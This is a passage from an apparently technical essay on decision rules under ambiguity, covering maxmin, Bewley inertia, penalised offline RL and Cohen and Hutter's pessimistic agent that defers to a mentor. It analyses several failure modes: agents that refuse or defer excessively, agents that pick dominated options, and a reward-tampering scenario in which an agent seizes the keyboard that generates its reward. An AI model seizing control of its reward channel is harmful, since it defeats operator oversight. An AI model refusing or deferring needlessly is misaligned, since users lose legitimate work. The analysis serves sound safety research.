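where $V$ is the value of the next state. Applied to the two models with $p = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 50$, the approximation values Novel at 49, close to the exact 46.5. With $\lambda = 10$ it gives −35, although Novel never pays less than 0, and errors of this kind can make a penalised agent choose a dominated option.

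The derivation fits the algorithms only loosely, because its variance comes from chance in the real environment, while the algorithms mostly use disagreement between models. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the variance across an ensemble mixes the two. The difference matters because more data reduces disagreement but not chance. Suppose an action is known to yield 100 or 0 with equal probability. With $\lambda = 50$, the exponential formula applied to these outcomes gives about 28, however much data the agent has. Applied to the expected value under each model, it gives 50, because only one model is left.

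Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, study the version applied to outcomes. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning.) They prove that planning with a penalty on divergence is equivalent to planning with a matching type of risk aversion. If the penalty uses relative entropy, the matching type is entropic risk aversion. They recommend the soft version when there is no explicit set of models to plan against. Their offline algorithm, robust fitted-Z iteration, uses the equivalence to avoid estimating transition probabilities.

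For a single decision, subtracting a modest multiple of the standard deviation across models, instead of the variance, is exactly equivalent to maxmin over a range of priors. With $p = 0.7$ and a penalty of half a standard deviation, Familiar scores 51.5 and Novel 47.1, which are their expected utilities at $p = 0.47$. Unlike the rest of the soft group, MOReL sends the agent to a dead end with a large penalty if its models disagree by more than a threshold, so in practice it is close to the strict methods.

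| Preference | Closest learning method | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | NEUBAY | Same objective, with an approximate posterior |
| Maxmin | BCQ, BEAR, EMaQ, IQL | Equivalent if untried actions lead to a dead end |
| Maxmin | RAMBO | Worst case near the estimated model |
| α-maxmin | Bandit rules that add or subtract part of the margin | Exact for separate intervals |
| Multiplier, over outcomes | Robust fitted-Z iteration | Same objective |
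| Multiplier or exponential smooth, over models | MOPO, CBOP, MOBILE | Approximate, and depends on the penalty |

### One constant for belief and attitude

A penalty's constant combines a belief about how wide a range of models is possible with an attitude about how much that width should count against an option. In the two-arm bandit, a learner with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ subtracts 80 per cent of the usual margin. A pure maxmin learner with $\delta = 0.19$ subtracts the same amount. The first learner uses wider intervals and a little optimism, while the second uses narrower intervals and no optimism, but they make identical choices. A maxmin agent's set of priors mixes belief and attitude in the same way, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues wanted a rule that separates them.

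The distinction matters once evidence arrives. With two models, an α-maxmin agent that admits every $p$ and has $\alpha = 0.7$ ranks all options exactly as a maxmin agent with the range 0.3 to 0.7 does, and both take Familiar. If new data are nine times as likely under model 1 as under model 2, and both agents update every prior, the first agent's range is still 0 to 1, so it keeps taking Familiar. The second agent's range moves to about 0.79 to 0.95, and it switches to Novel.

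An observer couldn't have told the agents apart by watching their earlier choices between options whose payoffs depend on these two models. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses an earlier result that recovers a maxmin agent's set of distributions from its ranking of options. The set contains every distribution $P$ for which the agent is at least as cautious as someone who minimises expected loss under $P$. Applied to either of these agents, the method gives the range 0.3 to 0.7. The first agent admits a different range, which the method fails to recover because it assumes a pure worst-case attitude. Ghirardato and colleagues derive a set from the preferences that stay the same when both options are mixed with any third one, but this also gives 0.3 to 0.7 for both agents.

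Smooth ambiguity makes it easier to separate belief from attitude, because $\pi$ represents the first and $\varphi$ the second. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for the case where the agent believes that data could reveal the true model. Building on this, Ozbek describes experiments that recover each part from choices, even when both may vary with how well off the agent is. Each model assigns all its probability to its own group of states. Choices between lotteries with known odds first establish the utility scale. The experimenter then moves small amounts of utility from one state to another. Within a group, a gain in one state can exactly offset a loss in another, and the rate of exchange reveals their relative probabilities. Between groups, the compensation the agent requires reveals the weights on the models and the shape of $\varphi$.

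Ozbek's result for the standard smooth model requires at least three groups of states, so it doesn't cover the two-model example. The method also fails for a neutral agent, because gains and losses then offset each other between groups as well, and the agent's choices don't show which states belong to which model. A more basic difficulty is that a trained policy usually ranks only the actions available in its environment and has no preferences over bets on models. An engineer can avoid the inference by specifying the belief and the attitude separately in the code, but tuning a single $\lambda$ doesn't separate them.

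### Rewriting a mixed rule as a pessimistic one

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, argues that α-maxmin reduces to ordinary maxmin with a different set. Let $d^*$ be the option that α-maxmin picks with the set $C$, and let $P^+$ be the prior in $C$ under which $d^*$ does best. Form a new set $C'$ by mixing every prior in $C$ with $P^+$, giving $P^+$ the weight $1-\alpha$. For every option $d$,

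$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{P\in C'}U(d,P) &= \alpha\min_{P\in C}U(d,P) + (1-\alpha)\,U(d,P^+)\\
&\le \alpha\min_{P\in C}U(d,P) + (1-\alpha)\max_{P\in C}U(d,P).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the α-maxmin score of $d$, and the two sides are equal for $d^*$. Since $d^*$ has the highest α-maxmin score, it also has the highest minimum over $C'$.

In the three-option example with every $p$ admissible and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent takes Familiar, which does best at $p = 1$. A maxmin agent with the new range, 0.4 to 1, also takes Familiar.

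However, the new set depends on the menu, and finding it requires solving the original problem first. Suppose the agent gets a fourth option that pays 0 under model 1 and 130 under model 2. It now takes that option, and the equivalent range becomes 0 to 0.6. The evidence hasn't changed, so neither range can simply describe what the agent has learned. In general, no single set works for every menu, because an α-maxmin agent, unlike a maxmin agent, can turn down an even mixture of two equally good bets, as in the example with three models.

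Kosoy also claims that an agent with a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, loses little by the change. If the utility function is simple and $\alpha$ isn't too small, the new set still favours simple hypotheses. A complicated utility function would produce a biased simplicity prior, and a small $\alpha$ would produce a much narrower set, which shrinks to a single prior when $\alpha$ is 0. Kosoy presents the argument as a reduction for people who already accept Hurwicz's rule, not as a reason to accept it.

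## Paralysis: when caution leaves nothing to choose

Under any of these rules, a wide enough set of models can leave an agent with nothing it is willing to do. People usually call this paralysis. The word covers four separate failures, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

### Four ways to get stuck

The simplest failure is a tie. Suppose the evidence doesn't rule out a third model under which Familiar, Novel and Defer all yield 0. Every option now has a worst case of 0, so a maxmin agent can't rank them, however improbable the third model is.

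An agent can also fail to gather the data that would shrink its set of models. The maxmin agent in the repeated three-option example always defers, although one trial of Familiar would reveal the true model. Over 1,000 rounds under model 1, it earns 45,000 when it could have earned 99,970.

An agent that acts only when all its priors agree can be left with no ranking of its options. If $p$, the probability of model 1, can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each option beats each of the others under some admissible prior, so the agent has no reason to choose any option.

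Finally, doing nothing may be as dangerous as acting. Suppose a drug cures a patient under model 1 and kills the patient under model 2. Without the drug, the patient dies within the hour under model 1 and recovers under model 2. Giving the drug, withholding it, and calling a doctor who is an hour away all have the same worst case, in which the patient dies.

### Rules that only exclude options

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory that drops the completeness axiom. His agent prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps to its status quo unless it prefers something else.

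In the three-option example with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, an agent stays with whichever of Defer, Familiar and Novel it starts with. Small improvements to another option don't change this. An agent that starts with Defer would switch to Familiar only if Familiar's payoff rose by more than 3 units under both models. Inertia differs from caution because it keeps the agent doing whatever it was already doing, even if that was the riskiest option.

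Other rules for incomplete preferences determine which options are permissible. Maximality, often associated with the statistician Peter Walley, excludes an option only if some single alternative does better under every prior. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, is stricter and permits an option only if it is best under at least one prior. With $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, both rules exclude Defer and permit Familiar and Novel.

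To see how E-admissibility and maximality differ, suppose Familiar yields only 55 under model 1 and 20 under model 2, and every $p$ is admissible. Defer is best when $p$ is below 0.45 and Novel is best when it is above, so Familiar is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it, because Familiar beats Novel under model 2 and Defer under model 1. If the agent can randomise, maximality excludes Familiar too, because taking Novel one time in three and Defer otherwise yields about 63 under model 1 and 30 under model 2, which is better than Familiar under both.

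These rules have the merit of not going beyond the evidence. But a program has to output some action, so its designer must add a way of choosing among the permissible options. The wider the set of priors, the more options are permissible and the more the agent's behaviour depends on the method the designer added. Maxmin is one such method, though it brings back the risk of ties. "Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model", by Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, uses the same set of priors for the incomplete ranking and the maxmin ranking that completes it.

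### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case but can ask for help. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history, so the environment never has to return to an earlier state. The agent gives every model $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

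At each step the agent ranks the models by their current weight and keeps the likeliest until their weights add up to more than $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If the weights are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, an agent with $\beta = 0.8$ keeps two models and one with $\beta = 0.9$ keeps three. It then finds the policy

$$\pi_t^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}).$$

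Here $\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has kept, $h_{<t}$ is the history so far, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is maxmin over a credible region.

The mentor is a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action on the agent's behalf. Besides its weights over world-models, the agent keeps weights over the policies the mentor might be following. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to their weights, and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst-case value is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

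They suggest, for example, drawing the random amount uniformly between 0 and 2. A mentor who looks 0.3 better then gets to choose 15 per cent of the time. Since no value is above 1, the comparison alone makes the agent ask the mentor at most half the time, whereas the agent always asks when the zero condition is met.

The zero condition resolves ties directly. Consider a model that matches the true environment until step one million and predicts zero reward from then on. It has a short description, and no earlier data can contradict it. If the agent still has this model in its set at step one million, every action has a worst case of 0, so the agent asks the mentor. The mentor's action earns a positive reward, and Bayes' rule eliminates the model. This only works if real rewards are never 0, so Cohen and Hutter assume that every true reward is at least some fixed positive number. Under that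 assumption, the zero condition arises only finitely many times.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to 0. The models in the agent's set become accurate about the consequences of anything that keeps happening, including the mentor's actions. If the mentor kept looking better, the agent would keep asking and would learn what the mentor's actions lead to. Its worst-case value for copying the mentor would then rise until the agent no longer needed to ask.

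These results compare the two policies from the agent's current position, so an agent that has already done irreversible damage can still satisfy them if the mentor would do no better from there. The results also give no rates of convergence. For example, if the probability of asking at step $t$ were $1/t$, it would fall to 0, but the agent would keep asking occasionally forever. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in fully general environments because some mistakes can't be undone.

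They also give a small example in which the agent outperforms its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Whatever $\beta$ is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent about to choose tails and then alternate would have a value of only 0.737, so it needs more heads to match the mentor.

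A high $\beta$ therefore doesn't make the agent a copy of its mentor. An observer who tested the sequence for a bias towards heads would eventually become 99 per cent sure that it was biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end in an action, and it happens when the current history is in the set. Cohen's forum post about the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The designer needs only an upper limit on the computation required to check for this event, not a formal definition of it.

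Let $\mu$ be the true environment. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never takes the action that makes $E$ happen for the first time. If $E$ ever happens, the mentor chose the action that caused it.

The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true environment until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list contains every model within some limit on computation. If checking for $E$ takes little enough computation, $\mu_E$ is also within that limit, so it has a positive prior weight.

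Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and the true model $\mu$ give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their weights. If $\mu$ keeps a reasonable weight, $\mu_E$ does too.

The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far. Its reciprocal, $1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$, behaves like the price of a share with no expected profit. If the price had more than a $1/c$ chance of ever rising by a factor of $c$, someone could make money on average by buying at the start and selling after such a rise. So with probability at least $1-1/c$, the true model's weight never falls to $1/c$ of its starting value, and neither does the weight of $\mu_E$.

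The agent adds models to its set until they cover more than $\beta$ of the total weight, so the set includes every model whose weight is above $1-\beta$. Setting $c = w(\mu_E)/(1-\beta)$ keeps $\mu_E$ in the set throughout, except with the probability the theorem allows. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers another policy if it has a positive worst case, and if none does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses.

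### What the guarantee costs

By the definition of $c_E$, the product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is just the prior weight of $\mu_E$. Suppose that weight is one in a million and the designer will accept a 1 per cent chance that the agent ever causes $E$. Then

$$\frac{1-\beta}{10^{-6}} = 0.01, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-\beta = 10^{-8}.$$

The agent has to plan for every model with a probability above one in a hundred million.

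A weight of one in a million is optimistic. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, that weight corresponds to only 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, so that the true model has a large weight when the agent takes over. This raises $w(\mu)$ but leaves $c_E$ unchanged. If recognising $E$ adds 40 bits to the description of the true model, $c_E$ is about one in a trillion. A 1 per cent failure bound then requires $1-\beta$ to be about one in a hundred trillion or less, however long the agent watches the mentor.

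The bound also assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list and that $E$ is simple enough to check. The theorem covers only actions that cause $E$ immediately. As michaelcohen notes, "taking an action that will probably cause $E$ later" is also an event, but it may take much more computation to check. The theorem doesn't restrict the mentor, so it is reassuring only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause the disaster. Computing the agent's choices is intractable except with very simple lists of models. If real rewards do sometimes reach 0, only the performance results fail.

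In the same post, michaelcohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. It would need more observations before acting at all, and might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment that a safe $\beta$ might produce an agent that always defers to its mentor. The theorem rules out deferring forever, because the probability of asking falls to 0 for every $\beta$ below 1. But it gives no rate for that fall, so Shah's description could be accurate for as long as anyone runs the agent. Shah also doubted that a method with no information about human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

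An informal argument supports a much lower $\beta$. Suppose the agent has two explanations of its rewards, that they reflect how satisfied its operators are or which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. Under the second explanation, seizing the keyboard is an excellent plan, and an ordinary Bayesian might try it to find out which explanation is right. A pessimist that keeps both explanations won't, because seizing the keyboard would make the operators unhappy, so ordinary good work has a higher worst case. The argument requires only that $\beta$ be high enough to include the first explanation, and that explanation is probably quite likely. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they recommend taking the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half.

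### Later agents that ask for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only tries to act as a demonstrator would. It takes the worst case over models of the demonstrator instead of models of the world. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives both 0.5, the agent takes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help 20 per cent of the time.

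They prove that the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities over all time is finite, so the expected number of requests for help in $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. They tested the agent in a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients and about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 involved a client's request, the agent asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. This is encouraging, but the agent does not try to do better than the demonstrator.

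*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting an agent maximise reward while limiting how far it can depart from the cautious imitator. However, if two models of the demonstrator are each certain of a different action, the imitator gives both actions a probability of 0, and no policy stays within the limit. The agent must therefore be free not to act, and ideally to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version to test.

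*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests a related safeguard, which blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. A setting $\alpha$ determines which theories count. The experiment used a bandit with ten arms, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the run. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the safeguard considered many theories and rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it performed much like a simpler safeguard that averaged over the theories. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests a mentor as a possible solution.

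The most recent agent in this line, from *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), is ambiguity-neutral and uses a single prior instead of a worst case over models. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent expects high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less often as time passes, so that the agent can learn from them.

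If the agent gives probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its predicted value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. If $L$ is one million, a probability of two in a million is enough to bring in a mentor. The agent is this cautious because bad outcomes carry a heavy penalty and its prior is broad enough to give every simple catastrophe some probability.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor does, provided that

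$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}.$$

Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant. Unlike the 2020 bound, this condition doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment. They also prove that the agent performs close to or better than the best of its mentors on all but about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

The requests for help can still take a very long time to fade. The expected number of steps on which the agent asks for a mentor because of low predicted value is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$. With $L$ at one million, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a prior weight $w(\mu)$ of one in a million on the true environment, the bound is about 1.4 billion steps. The random handovers also fade slowly. Under the schedule in the theorem, with the same $\gamma$, a mentor is still in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps and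 about 4 per cent after a trillion.

Nobody can compute this agent exactly, and an approximation may ask for help at different times. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, notes that a learned predictor can be accurate on its training data and wrong in situations the data never reached. A planner will tend to favour the situations where these errors are optimistic. One remedy is a more cautious threshold: if the error in predicted value is at most 0.2, an agent that asks for help at −0.8 instead of −1 never misses a request the ideal agent would have made. But when $L$ is one million, an error of one in a million in the probability of disaster changes the predicted value by about 1. Suwandi also shows that an approximate agent can ask for help at the right times and still fail to avoid the events that the ideal agent avoids.

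### How far the remedies go

A mentor can break ties and demonstrate actions that the agent would never have tried, but the agent may not be able to stop asking for help safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either keep querying its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead assumes that its lists include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also earn reward in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Its main extra assumption is, roughly, that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar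 ones.

A mentor who is safe alone may not be safe when taking over from the agent. In the coin example, with probability 1, the observer eventually becomes 99 per cent sure of a bias. If checking for this event takes little enough computation and $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor will probably make the decisive flip, even though the mentor alone would rarely have reached that point. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern, since their mentors also inherit the results of others' earlier actions.

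A baseline policy can do part of a mentor's job without a person, because the agent can always fall back on it. But the agent may never collect data on anything else, and a baseline that was safe when the designer chose it may become dangerous if circumstances change.

More data help only if the surviving models disagree about something that someone will observe. If a maxmin agent refuses to try Familiar, a designer or mentor has to try it instead. No amount of data from before $E$ can rule out the model in which reward is zero after $E$. That model makes Cohen and Hutter's agent safe, but there is a similar model for every harmless event that is equally simple and new. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never achieve it.

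Milder rules can break ties without a mentor. With the third model added to the three-option example, any rule that gives some weight to the other two models can still rank the options. An ambiguity-neutral agent will also explore, but it will sometimes take risks, including catastrophic ones, that a worst-case agent would have refused.

When inaction is dangerous too, a mentor or a baseline may not help. One reader commented that the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is a conservative that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance". In the drug example, suppose model 1 is nine times as likely as model 2 and a death counts as 0. An ambiguity-neutral agent gives the drug. So does Cohen and Hutter's agent with $\beta$ at 0.8, because it keeps only model 1. With $\beta$ at 0.95, it keeps both models, finds that every option has a worst case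 of 0, and leaves the decision to a doctor who may arrive too late.

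## Dominance: when caution picks a worse option

Choosing an option when another available option is better whichever model is true is harder to justify than being paralysed because every action might turn out badly. One option dominates another if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. If it does better under every model, the other option is strictly dominated.

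### What maxmin gets right

A maxmin agent never picks a strictly dominated option. Suppose $g$ has a higher expected utility than $f$ under every prior in the agent's set $C$, and let $P^*$ be the prior under which $g$ does worst. Then

$$\min_{P\in C}U(g,P) = U(g,P^*) > U(f,P^*) \ge \min_{P\in C}U(f,P),$$

so $g$ has the better worst case. The proof needs $P^*$ to exist, as it does for the closed sets in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. If the probability of model 2 could be anything above 0 but not 0 itself, an option paying 0 under model 1 and 10 under model 2 would beat a certain 0 under every prior, yet the lower limit would be 0 for both.

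Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that maximality and E-admissibility also exclude strictly dominated options. Interval dominance, an even more permissive rule, can permit them because it excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. Suppose one option has an expected utility of 2 under one model and 4 under another, while a second option has 1 and 3. The second is worse under both models, but interval dominance permits it because 3 is more than 2.

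| Rule | Strictly dominated options | Other dominated options |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with positive weight on every model | Never picks | Never picks |
| Smooth ambiguity and multiplier preferences, with the same weights | Never pick | Never pick |
| Maxmin, α-maxmin and minimax regret | Never pick | May pick in a tie |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Exclude | May permit |
| Interval dominance | May permit | May permit |
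| Average minus a large multiple of the standard deviation | May pick | May pick |

### Ties

If one option pays (0, 10) under the two models and another pays (0, 0), both have a worst case of 0. A maxmin agent that admits every prior may therefore choose the second option, although it pays the same as the first under one model and less under the other. Minimax regret can also allow a dominated choice if the agent can't randomise. Options paying (0, 10), (0, 5) and (10, 0) all have a maximum regret of 10, so the agent may choose the second although the first dominates it.

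*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment in which every policy has the same worst-case value. Two actions can move the agent from a state with no reward to one with a reward. The first works with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, so neither action ever works. For any other value the second action is better. With $\xi$ at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action earns about 6.2, and always choosing the first earns 4.5.

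They also tested PRISM, a popular program for analysing decision problems, on grids where an agent has to cross a slippery floor to reach a goal. The agent had two actions for each direction. One had a known chance of slipping, and the other had a range of possible chances with that figure as the maximum, so it could be better but not worse. On a grid of 100 squares, PRISM chose the better action in 22 per cent of squares when the worse action came first in the problem's definition, and in 90 per cent when the better one came first.

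The repair adds a second round of planning, which takes the policies with the best worst case and keeps those with the highest best case. If a single policy is left, nothing dominates it, because a dominating policy would also have survived both rounds. If several are left, the algorithm compares how quickly their values change as the model moves away from the worst or best case. The second round increased PRISM's running time from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds on the smallest grid and from about 49 to 54 seconds on one with 10,000 squares. The method assumes that the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about the others.

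A second criterion of this kind matters only when the tie is exact. If the alternative to (0, 10) gives 0.001 for certain, the agent takes the 0.001, and it would still do so if the 10 were a million. This agent also breaks the continuity axiom. It prefers (0, 10) to a certain 0, and a certain 0 to a certain loss of 1. Continuity requires some mixture of (0, 10) and the loss to be better than 0, but any chance of the loss makes the worst case negative. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem therefore no longer applies to the agent. Chandler calls a similar fix, which removes dominated options, "somewhat ad hoc", but also doubts that rationality forbids options that are only weakly dominated.

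The other repair is to use only priors that give every model some weight. If each model has a probability of at least 1 per cent, (0, 10) has an expected utility of at least 0.1 and beats (0, 0). Contaminating a base prior has this effect for any ε below 1, provided the base prior gives every model positive weight. But the data may not settle what the minimum weight should be. The minimum also makes the agent less cautious, because a large enough gain under an implausible model can outweigh a loss under the other. With a minimum of 1 per cent, the agent would accept a bet with utilities (−1, 200), whose lowest expected utility is 1.01.

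### Bets judged one at a time

Maxmin avoids strictly dominated options only among the options it actually compares. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes this a problem with two bets on a proposition $H$, such as rain tomorrow. Suppose the agent's probability for $H$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8:

| | $H$ true | $H$ false | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | −5 |
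| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone offers the agent bet A and then, immediately after, bet B. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming and learns nothing in between. If it judges each bet alone, it refuses both and gives up the certain gain of 5 from taking both. A Bayesian never refuses both, because A is worth taking if the probability of $H$ is below 0.6 and B is worth taking if it is above 0.4, so at least one is worth taking whatever the probability. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise probabilities.

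One reply is that the agent should choose between whole plans. Of the four plans in the table, taking both bets has the highest minimum. An agent that can't commit to a plan reaches the same result by looking ahead. If it has taken A, it will take B, because that guarantees 5 while refusing leaves a worst case of −5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B. Its first choice is therefore between 5 and 0, so it takes A. Sahlin and Weirich defend maxmin against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga accepts that the rule escapes it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

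Chandler proves that a maxmin agent takes at least one of the bets whatever its range of probabilities, as long as it knows that it will keep the same priors and continue to follow the rule. This guarantee doesn't hold for the more permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality. An agent using either one may refuse A without knowing what it will do about B, and may then refuse B as well.

In his original paper, Elga also argues against letting earlier choices affect later ones. If you care only about money, bet B has the same consequences for you whether you refused A or never heard of it, so he sees no reason why refusing A should oblige you to take B. Defenders of resolute choice disagree, because they think an agent can have reason to follow a plan even when the plan no longer serves its desires. We can apply maxmin here without settling this dispute. As Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise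 Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, an agent that has already accepted A faces a different choice, because B now removes its risk.

Mahtani gives another reason to reject the look-ahead reply, arguing that people with imprecise probabilities often decide on a whim and so can't predict what they will do about B. This is a good objection to maxmin as a description of people, but it is weaker against a program that applies the rule exactly, because the program's designer can work out what it will do.

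*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives a more realistic example, in which a trader can buy or sell one unit of an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. The trader puts the probability of 1 somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4. A maxmin trader who sees the price first refuses to trade at any price between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the price is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.2, independent of the asset's value. An order placed in advance, to buy at −0.2 and sell at 0.2, earns 0.2 on average whatever the asset turns out to be worth. Refusing to trade at either price earns nothing, so it's strictly dominated as a plan, even though each refusal looks prudent.

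An AI agent can make the same mistake if it penalises each step separately. Suppose it reduces each reward by $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of its networks' predictions, like the conservative bandit agent that Ni and colleagues tested. One network gives $H$ a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.8, so they predict 12.5 and −5 for A, and −7.5 and 10 for B. The average is 3.75 for A and 1.25 for B, and the standard deviation is 8.75 for each. If $\lambda$ is above about 0.43, the agent refuses both bets, although both networks predict that taking both yields exactly 5.

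Looking ahead doesn't help this agent, because it adds the two penalties. With $\lambda = 1$, the plan of taking both bets scores −12.5. This is the wrong worst case because one unknown affects both steps in opposite directions, so the bets can't both go badly. It would be correct if the bets depended on two unrelated propositions. To avoid the mistake, the agent has to measure disagreement about a plan's total reward, with each estimate of that total coming from a single network used from beginning to end.

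### Penalties on model disagreement

Even with a single decision, a penalty on disagreement between models can make an agent choose a strictly dominated option. Take two equally weighted models and a penalty of twice the standard deviation. A policy with value 1 under one model and 10 under the other has an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so it scores −3.5. A policy with value 0 under both models scores 0, so the agent chooses it even though it is worse under each model.

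The score of −3.5 also equals $1.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 10$. The agent is in effect giving the second model a probability of −50 per cent, so a better result under that model lowers the policy's score.

To find out which penalties are safe, let $m$ be the average over $N$ equally weighted models, $s$ the standard deviation and $\kappa$ the size of the penalty, so that an option's score is $S = m - \kappa s$. Suppose $g$ pays $d_i \ge 0$ more than $f$ under model $i$. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so

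$$S(g) - S(f) \;\ge\; m(d) - \kappa\, s(d).$$

Since no $d_i$ is negative, the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum. This gives

$$s(d)^2 = \frac1N\sum_i d_i^2 - m(d)^2 \;\le\; (N-1)\,m(d)^2,$$

and therefore

$$S(g) - S(f) \;\ge\; \big(1 - \kappa\sqrt{N-1}\big)\,m(d).$$

An improvement can never lower the score if $\kappa \le 1/\sqrt{N-1}$. Above that limit, an improvement concentrated on a single model can lower the score. The limit is 1 for two models, 0.5 for five and about 0.1 for a hundred. With unequal weights, the limit is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of the least likely model.

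With two models, the largest safe penalty lowers an option's score exactly to its worst case, but with more models it can leave the score higher. If four of five models give a payoff of 1 and the fifth gives 0, the option's score under the largest safe penalty is 0.6. Lowering it to the worst case of 0 takes a penalty of 2, which is four times the safe limit. A designer who wants that much caution should use the minimum payoff as the score.

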